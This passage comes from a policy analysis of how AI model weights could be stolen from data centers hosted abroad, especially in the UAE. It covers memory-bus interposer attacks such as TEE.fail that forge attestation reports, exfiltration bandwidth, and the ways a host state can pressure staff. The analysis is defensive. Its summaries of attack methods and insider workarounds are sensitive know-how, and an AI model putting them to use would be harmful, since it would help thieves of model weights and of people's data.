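Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's protection cannot work without the CPU's, so anyone who breaks into the isolated environment on the CPU effectively defeats both. In 2025, several groups of researchers attacked the CPU's protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and its slot.

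In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the interposer to observe encrypted memory traffic. In Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used one to read and change protected memory. Intel acknowledges that attackers could use either method to obtain attestation keys, the secret keys a machine uses to sign its reports. Both attacks targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates single programs, on third-generation Xeon processors. SecurityWeek reported that they worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory. An operator with new servers could therefore have dismissed them.

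TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue made public in October 2025, works with DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers also extracted signing keys from an isolated environment on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, even though AMD's newest countermeasure was on.

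Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report building theirs for under $1,000 with secondhand parts, and say a hobbyist could do the same. To use it, they needed physical access to the inside of the server and control of its operating system.

The attack exploits a weakness in the CPU's memory encryption. The same data in the same memory location always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they represent. This works only for data with few possible values, so it probably can't be used to read a model's weights directly. The researchers instead used it to extract an attestation key.

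A stolen attestation key does more damage than one stolen model file, because its holder can sign false reports for other machines. Chuang and colleagues forged a report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its description of the software was nonsense, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran programs without protection while the checks showed a protected machine. A developer relying on those checks alone would have sent the key to the weights to a machine whose contents could be read by anyone controlling it.

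The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research. But such evidence would be hard to find if an intelligence service had used the attack in a building it could enter at will.

### "Out of scope"

Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that its memory encryption is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. It had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and did not plan to list them in the public catalog of security flaws. For attacks like Battering RAM, it pointed to a memory-checking mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that gives additional protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

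Nvidia does not appear to have published a reply, and its position is harder to defend. Its white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, dated two months before TEE.fail became public, lists protection against interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory as a goal and excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks." But it leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the CPU makers, who never promised to stop interposers. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper could reasonably have believed that the whole data path was safe from a $1,000 interposer.

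Intel has told the researchers that software updates cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors, so they cannot fix this problem. An older Intel design for personal computers did vary the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Intel has since discontinued that design, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defenses against these attacks, describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

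The CPU makers expect the operator to provide physical security, which is reasonable for a company that runs its own building with its own people. At a data center in Abu Dhabi, the guards, technicians and managers who provide that security live in the host state, so protection against a physical attack by local staff depends on the same local workforce.

### Who gets time alone with an open server

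Without confidential computing, a developer has to trust almost everyone who can reach a running machine or log in to its management controller. Confidential computing narrows this group to people who can open a server, add something to it and put it back into service without anyone looking closely.

The people who can touch a server most obviously include server technicians and visiting engineers. Warehouse staff can too, because new servers may wait in crates for weeks, and so can anyone with access to the bench where technicians repair servers taken off the floor. The managers and guards who decide how long these people are alone with a server matter almost as much.

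A technician with an interposer would still lack the researchers' control of the operating system, which administrators in another country normally hold. That is a real obstacle to a technician acting alone, but a host intelligence service could get around it by sending a specialist to work on the machine unsupervised or by recruiting a second person who has the passwords. The service could afford the attack and might also have enough time for it. The Ethereum forum post gives about 15 minutes for the attack, and even if fitting the device and preparing the machine took several hours, a server down for repair would be available for that long.

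Developers can make the attack less useful by restricting which machines they trust. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines by certificate, and Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the user accepts only a list of specific processors in places known to be secure. Without such a list, an attacker could buy a server on the open market, extract its key anywhere, and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. The list means the attacker needs one of the processors in the building that local staff look after.

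Nobody can fit an interposer while a server is running, so the operator and the developer should at least see an interruption. A developer could withhold the key from any machine that has come back from repair until someone other than the repairer has inspected its memory slots. This check takes little effort, but it depends on the inspector's skill and honesty.

### Serving a finished model and training a new one

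A data center that serves a finished model runs it to answer customers' requests. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE this way. The weights do not change during serving, and a single server may hold a complete copy. In one test, Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion parameters, or individual weights, on four of the eight GPUs in one server. A serving site with a thousand servers may therefore hold hundreds of complete copies of the model, any one of which would be enough for a thief.

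Confidential computing suits this kind of site because the model fits inside one isolated environment, the slowdown is small, and the software that must pass the attestation check can stay the same for weeks.

Protecting a model is more complicated during training. The weights change constantly and are spread across many servers, so someone who opens one machine may get only a fragment. But the developer regularly saves complete copies, called checkpoints, so that a hardware fault doesn't destroy weeks of work, and many machines and engineers need access to the storage that holds them. The developer's engineers also change the training software often, and the attestation check has to accept each new version. A training site may hold an unreleased model, along with the code and methods that produced it. The code and methods could be worth more to a rival than the weights.

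The protection also causes a larger slowdown in training. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to protect. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange data constantly. A developer in a hurry to finish a model will be tempted to leave the protection off.

Konstantin Pilz, then a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told Transformer in late 2024 that it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models if companies trained them abroad, partly because the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft there. Officials at BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, considered training models abroad riskier than serving them there, as shown by the bureau's January 2025 guidelines, which may no longer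 be in force. Approved operators needed permission to train the most advanced models outside a list of close partner countries. They could serve such models more widely, and could fine-tune them (train a finished model further) if this took no more than a quarter of the original computation.

### Model size and outgoing traffic

A thief who gets access to readable weights still has to move them out of the building. Over a network, the time this takes depends on the size of the model and how much data the thief can send unnoticed. Asad and Grunseid tested the first two models in the table, and the third is hypothetical. The times are simple arithmetic, assuming a steady connection.

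| Model | Approximate size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 229 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 115 gigabytes | 15 minutes | 1 day | 11 days |
| 397 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 400 gigabytes | 53 minutes | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 terabytes | 4.5 hours | 19 days | 6 months |

Operators often store the weights with fewer bits per parameter to make a model cheaper to run, which also makes it quicker to steal.

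A serving site can operate under a tight limit on outgoing data because its answers are mostly text. Sending customers 100,000 words a second would take only about 5 megabits per second. With a tight limit, stealing the model would take days or weeks instead of minutes, which would give the operator time to notice. A patient thief could still hide a small stream of stolen data among the answers. In its guidelines, BIS therefore asked operators to set a limit for each connection based on what it legitimately needs. Images and video would need much higher limits. At a training site, engineers may have good reasons to send entire checkpoints to another data center, so a stolen copy could look like another backup.

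Confidential computing does not replace these limits. An attestation report shows which software a machine has loaded, but that software may still have flaws. A hacker who exploits one could make the approved program send out the weights without help from any local employee.

The limit applies only to traffic that passes through the equipment enforcing it, so local staff can help a thief get around it. A network technician could connect a second line that bypasses that equipment. Someone who already has readable weights could copy all two terabytes to a drive smaller than a finger and try to carry it past the guards. If an operator restricts its network connections well, a foreign intelligence service has more reason to seek help from people who work in the building.

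## How a host state can pressure employees

The protection a data center needs depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the money, skill, staff and existing access behind an operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop attackers in OC3 and below.

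| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs, sound passwords, an ordinary cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guards, visitor logs, managed encryption keys, regular security training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat program, few people with access to weights, sweeps for hidden devices |
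| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Confidential computing, tests of employees' integrity, a ban on devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Supervised access for everyone, a fully isolated network, protection equal to that for US Top Secret material |

RAND's security scale first addresses insiders at SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write out its requirements.

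A host state is hard to place on this scale. Its hackers might be no better than OC3 or OC4, but its police can enter the data center, so it doesn't have to hack in. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, though it briefly warns that companies will find weights "significantly harder" to secure where intelligence services use state power on their own soil. It also expects that companies will need help from the national security community to reach SL5, but at a site in Abu Dhabi, the nearest security services belong to the host state.

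RAND's evidence on people is also thinner than its evidence on software. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, two specialized in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of agents. A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found more agreement. Its participants rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. It covers the methods and know-how behind AI models, which can leak in a conversation, so its results apply better to engineers at a training site than to a technician who replaces power supplies.

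### What AI developers promise about insiders

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, set out its security rules in a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it has revised several times since. The 2025 versions required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models that might seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, the ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

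The revision, which Anthropic called minor, put insiders under government pressure outside the standard's scope, even if they aren't sophisticated. In this policy, "sophisticated" insiders are mainly those who hold, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A cloud provider's technician who can open a server but has no such permission would seem to count as a basic insider, whom the standard covers. The standard stops covering that technician once a government starts to pressure them, for example through police threats.

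Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4, and described the security measures as protecting the weights against non-state threats. The policy's test for the standard was also whether it gave strong protection against non-state attackers. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included measures against insiders, such as several levels of clearance, a program for reporting insider risks, fake model weights as bait, and regular searches for listening devices.

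Excluding state-compromised insiders was at least candid, since few companies could honestly promise to stop them. The exclusion matters more for a model that runs abroad. If the weights of the Anthropic models that Microsoft offers in the UAE are on machines there, the excluded threat includes insiders compromised by the UAE government.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has used version 3.3 since May 26. Its published summaries of the changes in versions 3.0 to 3.3 don't mention insiders. The exclusion is therefore good evidence of what the company thought it could defend against in 2025, but weaker evidence of what it now aims to defend against.

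The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security at roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. RAND's measures address insider threats only at levels above SL2.

### Payment

Money can work on anyone, and according to RAND, offering it is less risky for the recruiter than people assume because an intelligence officer can hide who they work for. The officer can pose as a market researcher or as someone from a rival company, and pay an employee to "try out" a new product that records its surroundings. The employee may never learn that a government was involved. If the employee does a small favor, such as copying one harmless file, the officer can later use it as blackmail to get a larger one.

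The best-documented case at an American technology company began in San Francisco and involved Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. According to prosecutors, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents who posted on Twitter, in exchange for a watch worth $42,000 and two transfers of $100,000 each (The Straits Times, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). A summary of the court's opinion, *SCOTUS* (2026), puts the transfers at $300,000.

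In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, of fraud, and of falsifying a document to obstruct the FBI. He received three and a half years in prison. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the obstruction conviction because Abouammo had written a fake invoice at his home in Seattle and should have been tried for it there, not in California. The US Supreme Court's *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026) did not affect the foreign-agent and fraud convictions, and it sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit. Abouammo had left prison a year before the ruling.

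Prosecutors say a second employee, a Saudi engineer at Twitter named Ali Alzabarah, took far more data. In 2015 he allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts, including some belonging to people the Saudi police were seeking. He flew to Saudi Arabia after Twitter confronted him that December and has never stood trial on the charges.

Saudi officials obtained information about Twitter users from Ahmad Abouammo, an employee there. At a data center, information about people would be in the logs and customers' files. Abouammo's job gave him a plausible reason to look at users' information, so the Saudis did not need a senior engineer with special permissions. He earned a Silicon Valley salary, and a guard or cleaner who sends most of a much smaller wage to relatives abroad might take a risk for a few months' pay.

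For well-paid Americans, a job offer may be more persuasive than a bribe, and it is usually legal. In April 2025 a UAE brigadier general offered jobs to the departing staff of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team of about 30 people. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* reported that he contacted them through official Pentagon channels and invited them to move to Abu Dhabi to work on AI for the Emirati military. None of those who spoke to the publication wanted to go, though one said former colleagues were considering it.

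Nothing about the offer was improper, but about ten years earlier DarkMatter, an Emirati security company, had hired former US intelligence personnel for what they believed were jobs protecting the country's networks. According to Zero Day, they were soon building spying tools and hacking for the Emirati signals intelligence agency, and their targets eventually included dissidents and journalists. The US Justice Department later charged three of them under export-control and computer-crime laws.

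An American engineer at a data center in Abu Dhabi could be recruited in the same way, with a better job whose duties change after the engineer takes it. The engineer might also do small favors for officials in the hope of getting such a job. US citizens have a reason to refuse that most of their colleagues don't, because American prosecutors can charge them when they go home.

### Appeals to loyalty

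Appeals to patriotism work best on citizens. An officer can tell an Emirati compliance manager that the state only wants to know whether an Iranian company has been renting servers. That may even be true, and the manager may see no conflict with their duty to their employer. Embassies have long dealt with the same divided loyalty among their local staff.

The closest parallel inside a cloud company is from Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence service, had stored vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Some of the Microsoft employees in Israel who worked on the project had served in the unit. The Guardian later reported that senior executives worried that some Israel-based staff had not told headquarters everything they knew about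 how the unit used the service.

Microsoft hired an outside law firm to investigate. On September 25, 2025, Brad Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including that a unit of the Israeli defense ministry had used storage in the Netherlands, and had switched off some of the unit's services. His statement did not say that any employee had concealed anything, so the suspicion about local staff remains an allegation. No one has shown that Israel pressured them, either. Former soldiers on the staff may simply have trusted their old unit and asked it fewer questions than they would have asked a stranger.

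The servers were in another country. An operator that keeps its Emirati employees away from the hardware may still depend on them to describe how an Emirati government customer is using it.

Loyalty to the host state is a weak motive for third-country nationals and for most Americans, but RAND stresses that a recruiter can invent a cause to suit each person. The recruiter can pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or promise to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for well over a decade because she opposed US policy in Central America. An American in the Gulf may also reason that helping an allied government is hardly betrayal.

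### Threats of arrest

Any intelligence service can use money and persuasion, but a host state can also arrest people. Russia quickly won concessions from two of the world's largest companies by threatening to do so.

In September 2021, Google and Apple offered an app by the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny that told Russian voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that Russian agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under another name, but the agents came to her room and told her the deadline still applied. Apple's chief representative in Moscow reportedly faced a similar threat. Both companies removed the app on September 17, the first day of the parliamentary election.

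The removal is undisputed, and reports at the time said that Russian officials had threatened to prosecute local employees. The account of the visits to the executive's home and hotel room comes from the newspaper's sources, and no court has examined it. If that account is right, the agents got what they wanted from people in California by using the executive as a hostage, and she did not have to steal or alter anything. Moving her to a hotel failed, presumably because the agents could see who was staying there.

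That summer Russia had also passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices, which critics described as a way to get hostages. A state that hosts a data center doesn't need such a law, because a data center can't run without staff on site.

The host state can use arrest to pressure any employee in the country. Its own citizens have no other government to appeal to. Americans can appeal to Washington, and detaining one would seriously strain relations with the US, but an engineer on a company contract has no diplomatic immunity. In November 2018 a UAE court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying. The president pardoned him five days later, after British protests, though Emirati officials continued to call him a spy. The protests probably shortened his detention, but he had already been held for about six months. A Nepali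 guard or an Indian technician could expect less diplomatic attention.

A threat of arrest works best when the charge is plausible. Laws on cybercrime, state secrets or public morals can give police a real offense to cite, and an employee with something to hide is easier to threaten.

### Threats to relatives

RAND notes that states can pressure employees through their friends and family. Its examples include an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the relatives of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make the officers spy. China reportedly pressures relatives at home to control people who have moved abroad.

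An official might threaten an employee without violence, by mentioning a brother's business license or a daughter's university place. Citizens of the host state are the most exposed, because their parents, siblings and children usually live where the state can reach them. Officials can still use this pressure after an employee leaves the country, since an Emirati engineer transferred to Seattle would still have parents at home.

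Americans and senior foreign employees often bring a spouse and children with them, and the UAE can threaten these relatives too. Lower-paid migrants more often leave their families at home, out of the UAE's reach. The government of the country where the families live can still threaten them to pressure the employee.

### Visas and work permits

A host state can use residence permits to pressure any employee who is not a citizen. In the Gulf, a foreign worker's permission to stay generally depends on an employer's sponsorship and the authorities' approval, so the state can end a worker's career there without making an accusation. An official can refuse a renewal on security grounds or leave the application undecided, in which case a worker who complains to the employer can point only to the delay.

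Third-country nationals, who probably make up most of the workforce, are easier to pressure with the threat of losing a permit than either Emiratis or Americans. Losing a permit may be a disaster for a technician from Kerala or Manila who has borrowed money to take the job or whose pay supports several relatives. An American technician with savings and a transferable career would have to fly home, but the setback would be brief.

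Permits also give the state influence over who works at the data center. If the authorities keep turning down the operator's preferred candidates, the operator will eventually hire people they approve. The state can also use permits to pressure the company itself. An operator with idle chips and forty technicians waiting for visas has a strong reason to make concessions to the state on other matters.

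### Lawful orders and secrecy

A host state can often give an order instead of recruiting anyone. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have laws and intelligence services that serve interests different from Washington's. The paper, which Google's philanthropic arm funded, leaves a country-by-country comparison of these powers to later work.

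The host state directs an order to whoever can carry it out or accept it on the company's behalf, such as the local manager, the lawyer, or perhaps an administrator. Foreign nationality does not protect an employee from such an order. An American who runs an Emirati subsidiary is subject to Emirati courts in the same way as an Emirati.

Secrecy makes such an order much more powerful, because headquarters can't challenge an order it doesn't know about. Suppose a court orders the data center manager to admit two technicians and forbids the manager to tell anyone. The manager must then either deceive the employer or commit a crime by informing headquarters. The usual terms of insider security don't fit this case, since they assume that the insider is breaking the law. Here the host state's law requires the manager to betray the employer, and its prosecutors are very unlikely to charge the manager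 for doing so.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far Emirati law allows this in practice, because secret orders leave few public traces. An operator can ask its local lawyers in advance which authorities could issue such an order and whether the recipient may legally consult headquarters. The answers matter more for logs and customers' files than for model weights. A judge can plausibly demand records for a criminal investigation, but a demand for a complete AI model would be harder to explain and would probably cause a dispute with the US government.

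RAND describes a milder form of pressure, in which executives knowingly give a government access, sometimes for payment. It also describes organizational leverage, in which an investor or business partner uses an innocent-looking collaboration to get access from a company. G42 is already the developer, the landlord or both at the UAE sites, so any such proposal would come up in ordinary business meetings.

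### Agents on the payroll

An intelligence service can also get its own person hired, which RAND calls candidate placement. This takes longer than bribery but gives more reliable access. Because many employers look for the same qualifications, a service can train people before it has chosen a target.

In a complaint that became public in August 2022, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, claimed that the Indian government had forced the company to hire at least one of its agents. He said this person would have had access to large amounts of sensitive data because too many employees could reach Twitter's live systems. Twitter, which had fired Zatko that January, called his complaint inaccurate. In September he told a Senate committee that the FBI had warned Twitter of at least one Chinese intelligence agent among its staff.

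Zatko made the claims to US authorities, so he risked legal penalties if he lied, and he had been in a position to know. But he had also fallen out with his employer. Neither he nor anyone else has publicly identified the Indian agent or shown what the person obtained, and no criminal case has tested the claim, so it remains an allegation.

The host state's intelligence service could place an agent with a data center contractor more easily than with the operator. A guard company that depends on government licenses is unlikely to refuse a recommended candidate, and employment quotas for citizens could also help. The agent could instead be a third-country technician with a good record who is also paid by the service. Such a technician would attract less suspicion than a citizen and might apply for jobs at several sites.

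With every other method, an employee who receives a threat or an offer may report it to the employer. Placement avoids this risk because the agent took the job in order to spy.

### When the pressure comes from a third country

The US government's main worry in the Gulf has been China, but a Chinese intelligence officer in Abu Dhabi has fewer options than an Emirati one. The Chinese officer can offer money, appeal to loyalty, threaten relatives in China, and try to place an agent, but cannot cancel an Emirati work permit, send the police to a hotel room, or obtain a court order. Chinese citizens and people with close family in China are the most exposed. The officer has little to offer an Indian or Filipino technician besides money.

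The host state may be the operator's best ally against such an officer. Its police watch foreign spies, can check a suspicious contractor, and have their own reasons to keep another country's agents out of an expensive project. An operator that treats every Emirati official as an enemy would lose that help.

The two threats merge if the host state cooperates with the third state or chooses to ignore its activities. Zero Day recounts that in late 2023 US intelligence officials warned about G42's ties to the Chinese government and its intelligence services. The House Select Committee on China then alleged that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military. No court has ruled on these accusations. G42 later said it would divest from Chinese companies.

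An operator abroad may not know whom to call when someone tries to recruit an employee, because the host state may be behind the attempt. If a technician in Virginia reports that a stranger has offered money for photographs of a server, the company would naturally contact the FBI. In Abu Dhabi, the company would first have to guess who sent the stranger. If the stranger was working for the local authorities, telling them would reveal that the technician had talked.

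### Insiders at American sites

Insider risk also exists within the United States. Starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google in California, copied more than a thousand confidential files on the design of its AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. To avoid detection, he pasted the material into a notes application, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance of a Google building in December 2023 to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

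The case is a serious objection to the idea that American soil is safe. Google has one of the best security teams in the industry, and the company took more than a year to notice. Government vetting doesn't solve the problem either. RAND's list of human intelligence cases includes Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for allegedly sending military information to China for money. Abouammo, too, was an American working in San Francisco. There is no public evidence that insiders are recruited more often at sites in the Gulf than at sites in the US.

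But an employer in the United States that suspects a spy can go to the authorities and expect them to act. The FBI searched Ding's home, and a US court tried him. Two FBI agents flew from San Francisco to Seattle to question Abouammo. A Google employee threatened in California by a Chinese officer could ask the police for protection, but the executive in Moscow could not, because the threat came from the state that the police served.

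The US government can also issue secret orders to companies on its territory. The FBI, for example, uses national security letters to demand certain customer records, and usually forbids the recipient to discuss the letter. A foreign customer of an American data center in Virginia therefore faces some of the same risks as an American company in Abu Dhabi. An American developer protecting its own weights is much safer in Virginia, though, because the US government might want access to a model but has no interest in helping China steal one.

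A foreign state can pressure employees in the United States through their relatives or bribe them by bank transfer. Saudi Arabia obtained user data through Twitter employees without hosting any of the company's servers. When a data center is on a state's own territory, the state can also use arrests, permits and court orders to pressure staff.

### Why a friendly host might hold back

The UAE has a lot to lose by threatening an American company's staff. It depends on American chips, and G42's approval to receive them lasts only until April 2027. It wants American companies to invest billions of dollars in its data centers, and they would reconsider if officials started visiting their engineers at home. It also hosts US forces and relies on American weapons, both of which have mattered more to it since Iranian drones began hitting the Gulf.

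G42 has given up much to gain American trust, including its Chinese suppliers and investments, so it would be reckless for the Emirati authorities to seize a model that Emirati companies can rent legally. Stealing weights for China would be even more reckless, because discovery could end the whole arrangement with the United States.

These incentives may weaken as the data centers grow. Brookings warns that a host state can gain leverage once American companies depend on facilities they can't easily move. If a large part of a developer's computing power is in Abu Dhabi, the US government will hesitate to cut off chip supplies over the intimidation of one technician, and Emirati officials will know this.

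Dependence on the United States doesn't always deter a state from recruiting insiders. Saudi Arabia already relied heavily on American arms and military support when its official paid Abouammo for information on dissidents. The case also didn't stop the country from getting chips, since Humain was approved to receive them while Abouammo's appeal was still pending.

The Saudi official wanted information about particular critics, not Twitter's source code. A friendly government may consider such information a domestic matter. An Emirati intelligence service that would never risk its relationship with Washington over model weights might still ask a local manager which customers a certain exile has been working with. Washington would be less likely to hear about that request than about one for model weights, and less likely to punish it.

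## What personnel vetting checks, and what it misses

Vetting means checking a person's background before giving them access, and checking again while they have it. Most security rules for staff start with vetting. At a data center abroad, an American operator has to rely on the host state's records for much of the checking.

### Who holds the records

An employer usually begins a full check by confirming that applicants are who they claim to be. It then looks for criminal records, contacts former employers and universities, and compares names with sanctions lists. For sensitive jobs, it also looks into debts and unexplained income, and asks about relatives, friends and business partners in other countries. Someone then has to weigh the results and decide whether to accept the applicant.

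A clean result goes out of date, so employers repeat some of the checks. The US government enrolls most of its positions in "continuous vetting", which routinely looks for new information about people already approved, according to the government handout *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. Agencies may also let someone start work on a preliminary decision, before the full investigation ends. An operator with an opening date to meet will want to do the same, but a technician with provisional access can open a server as easily as one who has been fully vetted.

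For a site in the UAE, the records are in these places:

| Check | Who has the information | How the host state could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The UAE's identity authority; the home country, for a foreigner's passport | Issue genuine papers in a false name |
| Criminal record | UAE police, and police wherever else the person has lived | Leave out an entry |
| Past jobs and degrees | Former employers and universities | Arrange a reference from a state-owned company |
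| Sanctions lists | Anyone, since the lists are public | Use a name that is not on them |
| Debts and income | Banks and a credit bureau that the UAE government owns | Pay in cash or through an account abroad |
| Foreign contacts | Mostly the applicant | Coach the applicant |

The sanctions check is the only one that can be run without anyone's cooperation. But it produces many false matches, because thousands of people share common Arabic and South Asian names, and these names can be spelled several ways in English.

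Third-country nationals are in some ways easier to check than Emiratis. A technician from Kerala who has worked in Qatar and Singapore has records in three countries that the UAE does not control, and the Emirati authorities would need some effort to fabricate that history. But an Indian police certificate does not cover the technician's recent contacts in Abu Dhabi.

The host state also learns from work permit applications who is about to join the site and in what job. Guards need a license from the local authorities, who run their own check and can refuse any applicant. If the operator hires a screening company in Dubai to do the vetting, that company's employees are local staff too.

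### Paragraph 18

The most detailed American rules on who may work in a data center abroad came from BIS, in its January 2025 guidelines for validated end users. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, as the guidelines are formally called, covers staff in its paragraph 18:

- The operator must plan how to vet everyone with access to the building or its computer systems, including administrators who never visit. The guidelines do not prescribe the content of this vetting.
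- Before people get unescorted access, the operator must check them against the US Treasury's sanctions lists.
- It should exclude anyone who has worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence service of Macau or of a country in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The same goes for anyone who has worked for a party on the sanctions lists or on the Entity List, the US register of organizations that need special permission to receive American technology.
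- If someone has worked for any other organization based in those countries, the operator has to look into ties that might lead the person to act on its behalf.
- The operator must run a program to detect and manage insider threats, following a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Because China is in Group D:5 and the UAE is not, the screening in Paragraph 18 covers past work for China and other listed countries, and for sanctioned parties, but not ties to the host state's own services.

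This would lead to odd decisions in the Gulf. The Chinese company Huawei is on the Entity List, so an operator should turn away a network engineer who once spent a year in Huawei's Dubai office. Lebanon is in Group D:5, so a Lebanese engineer who did compulsory service before the country ended conscription in 2007 might have to be escorted for the rest of their career. But a former officer of an Emirati intelligence service would pass both tests.

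The insider-threat program is the only part of paragraph 18 that could cover the host state. BIS wanted operators to pay particular attention to insiders who might enable access by "individuals or any other entities", a phrase broad enough to include an Emirati agency. The guidelines also required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, which suggests that someone at BIS had considered what a host government might do on its own territory. Operators also had to meet a US government security baseline, which included general screening of staff and contractors. But none of these provisions required operators to ask applicants whether they had worked for the host state.

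BIS treated the host government mainly as a guarantor. When it created VEU approval for data centers in October 2024, it said US agencies would consider whether the host country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. The applicant's national government would have to contact the Commerce and State Departments to give these assurances, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Such assurances make sense when the worry is that chips will end up in China, but they give an operator little help against the host government itself.

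### Removed in November 2026

Paragraph 18 remained in the regulations for almost two years but may never have governed any data center. BIS issued it as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system for licensing AI chips. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

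The announcement did not rescind the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. Supplement No. 10 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026.

A new rule on remote access to chips then took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and removes VEU approval for data centers, according to two law firm summaries, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators therefore no longer have to follow paragraph 18 to keep that approval.

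BIS kept a public list of validated end users (VEUs), but no data center appears to have been publicly named as holding the data center version of that status. The older, general VEU program did have members, including three facilities in China that BIS removed at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

The new rule gives data centers more to check about their customers. Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data center finds out whether Chinese companies own or control the customers who rent its computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign. Neither this account nor those of the two law firms mentions any duty to vet guards or technicians. Unless the US government has put staffing terms into unpublished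 agreements, American operators in the UAE now decide for themselves whom to vet and how.

### Borrowing from security clearances

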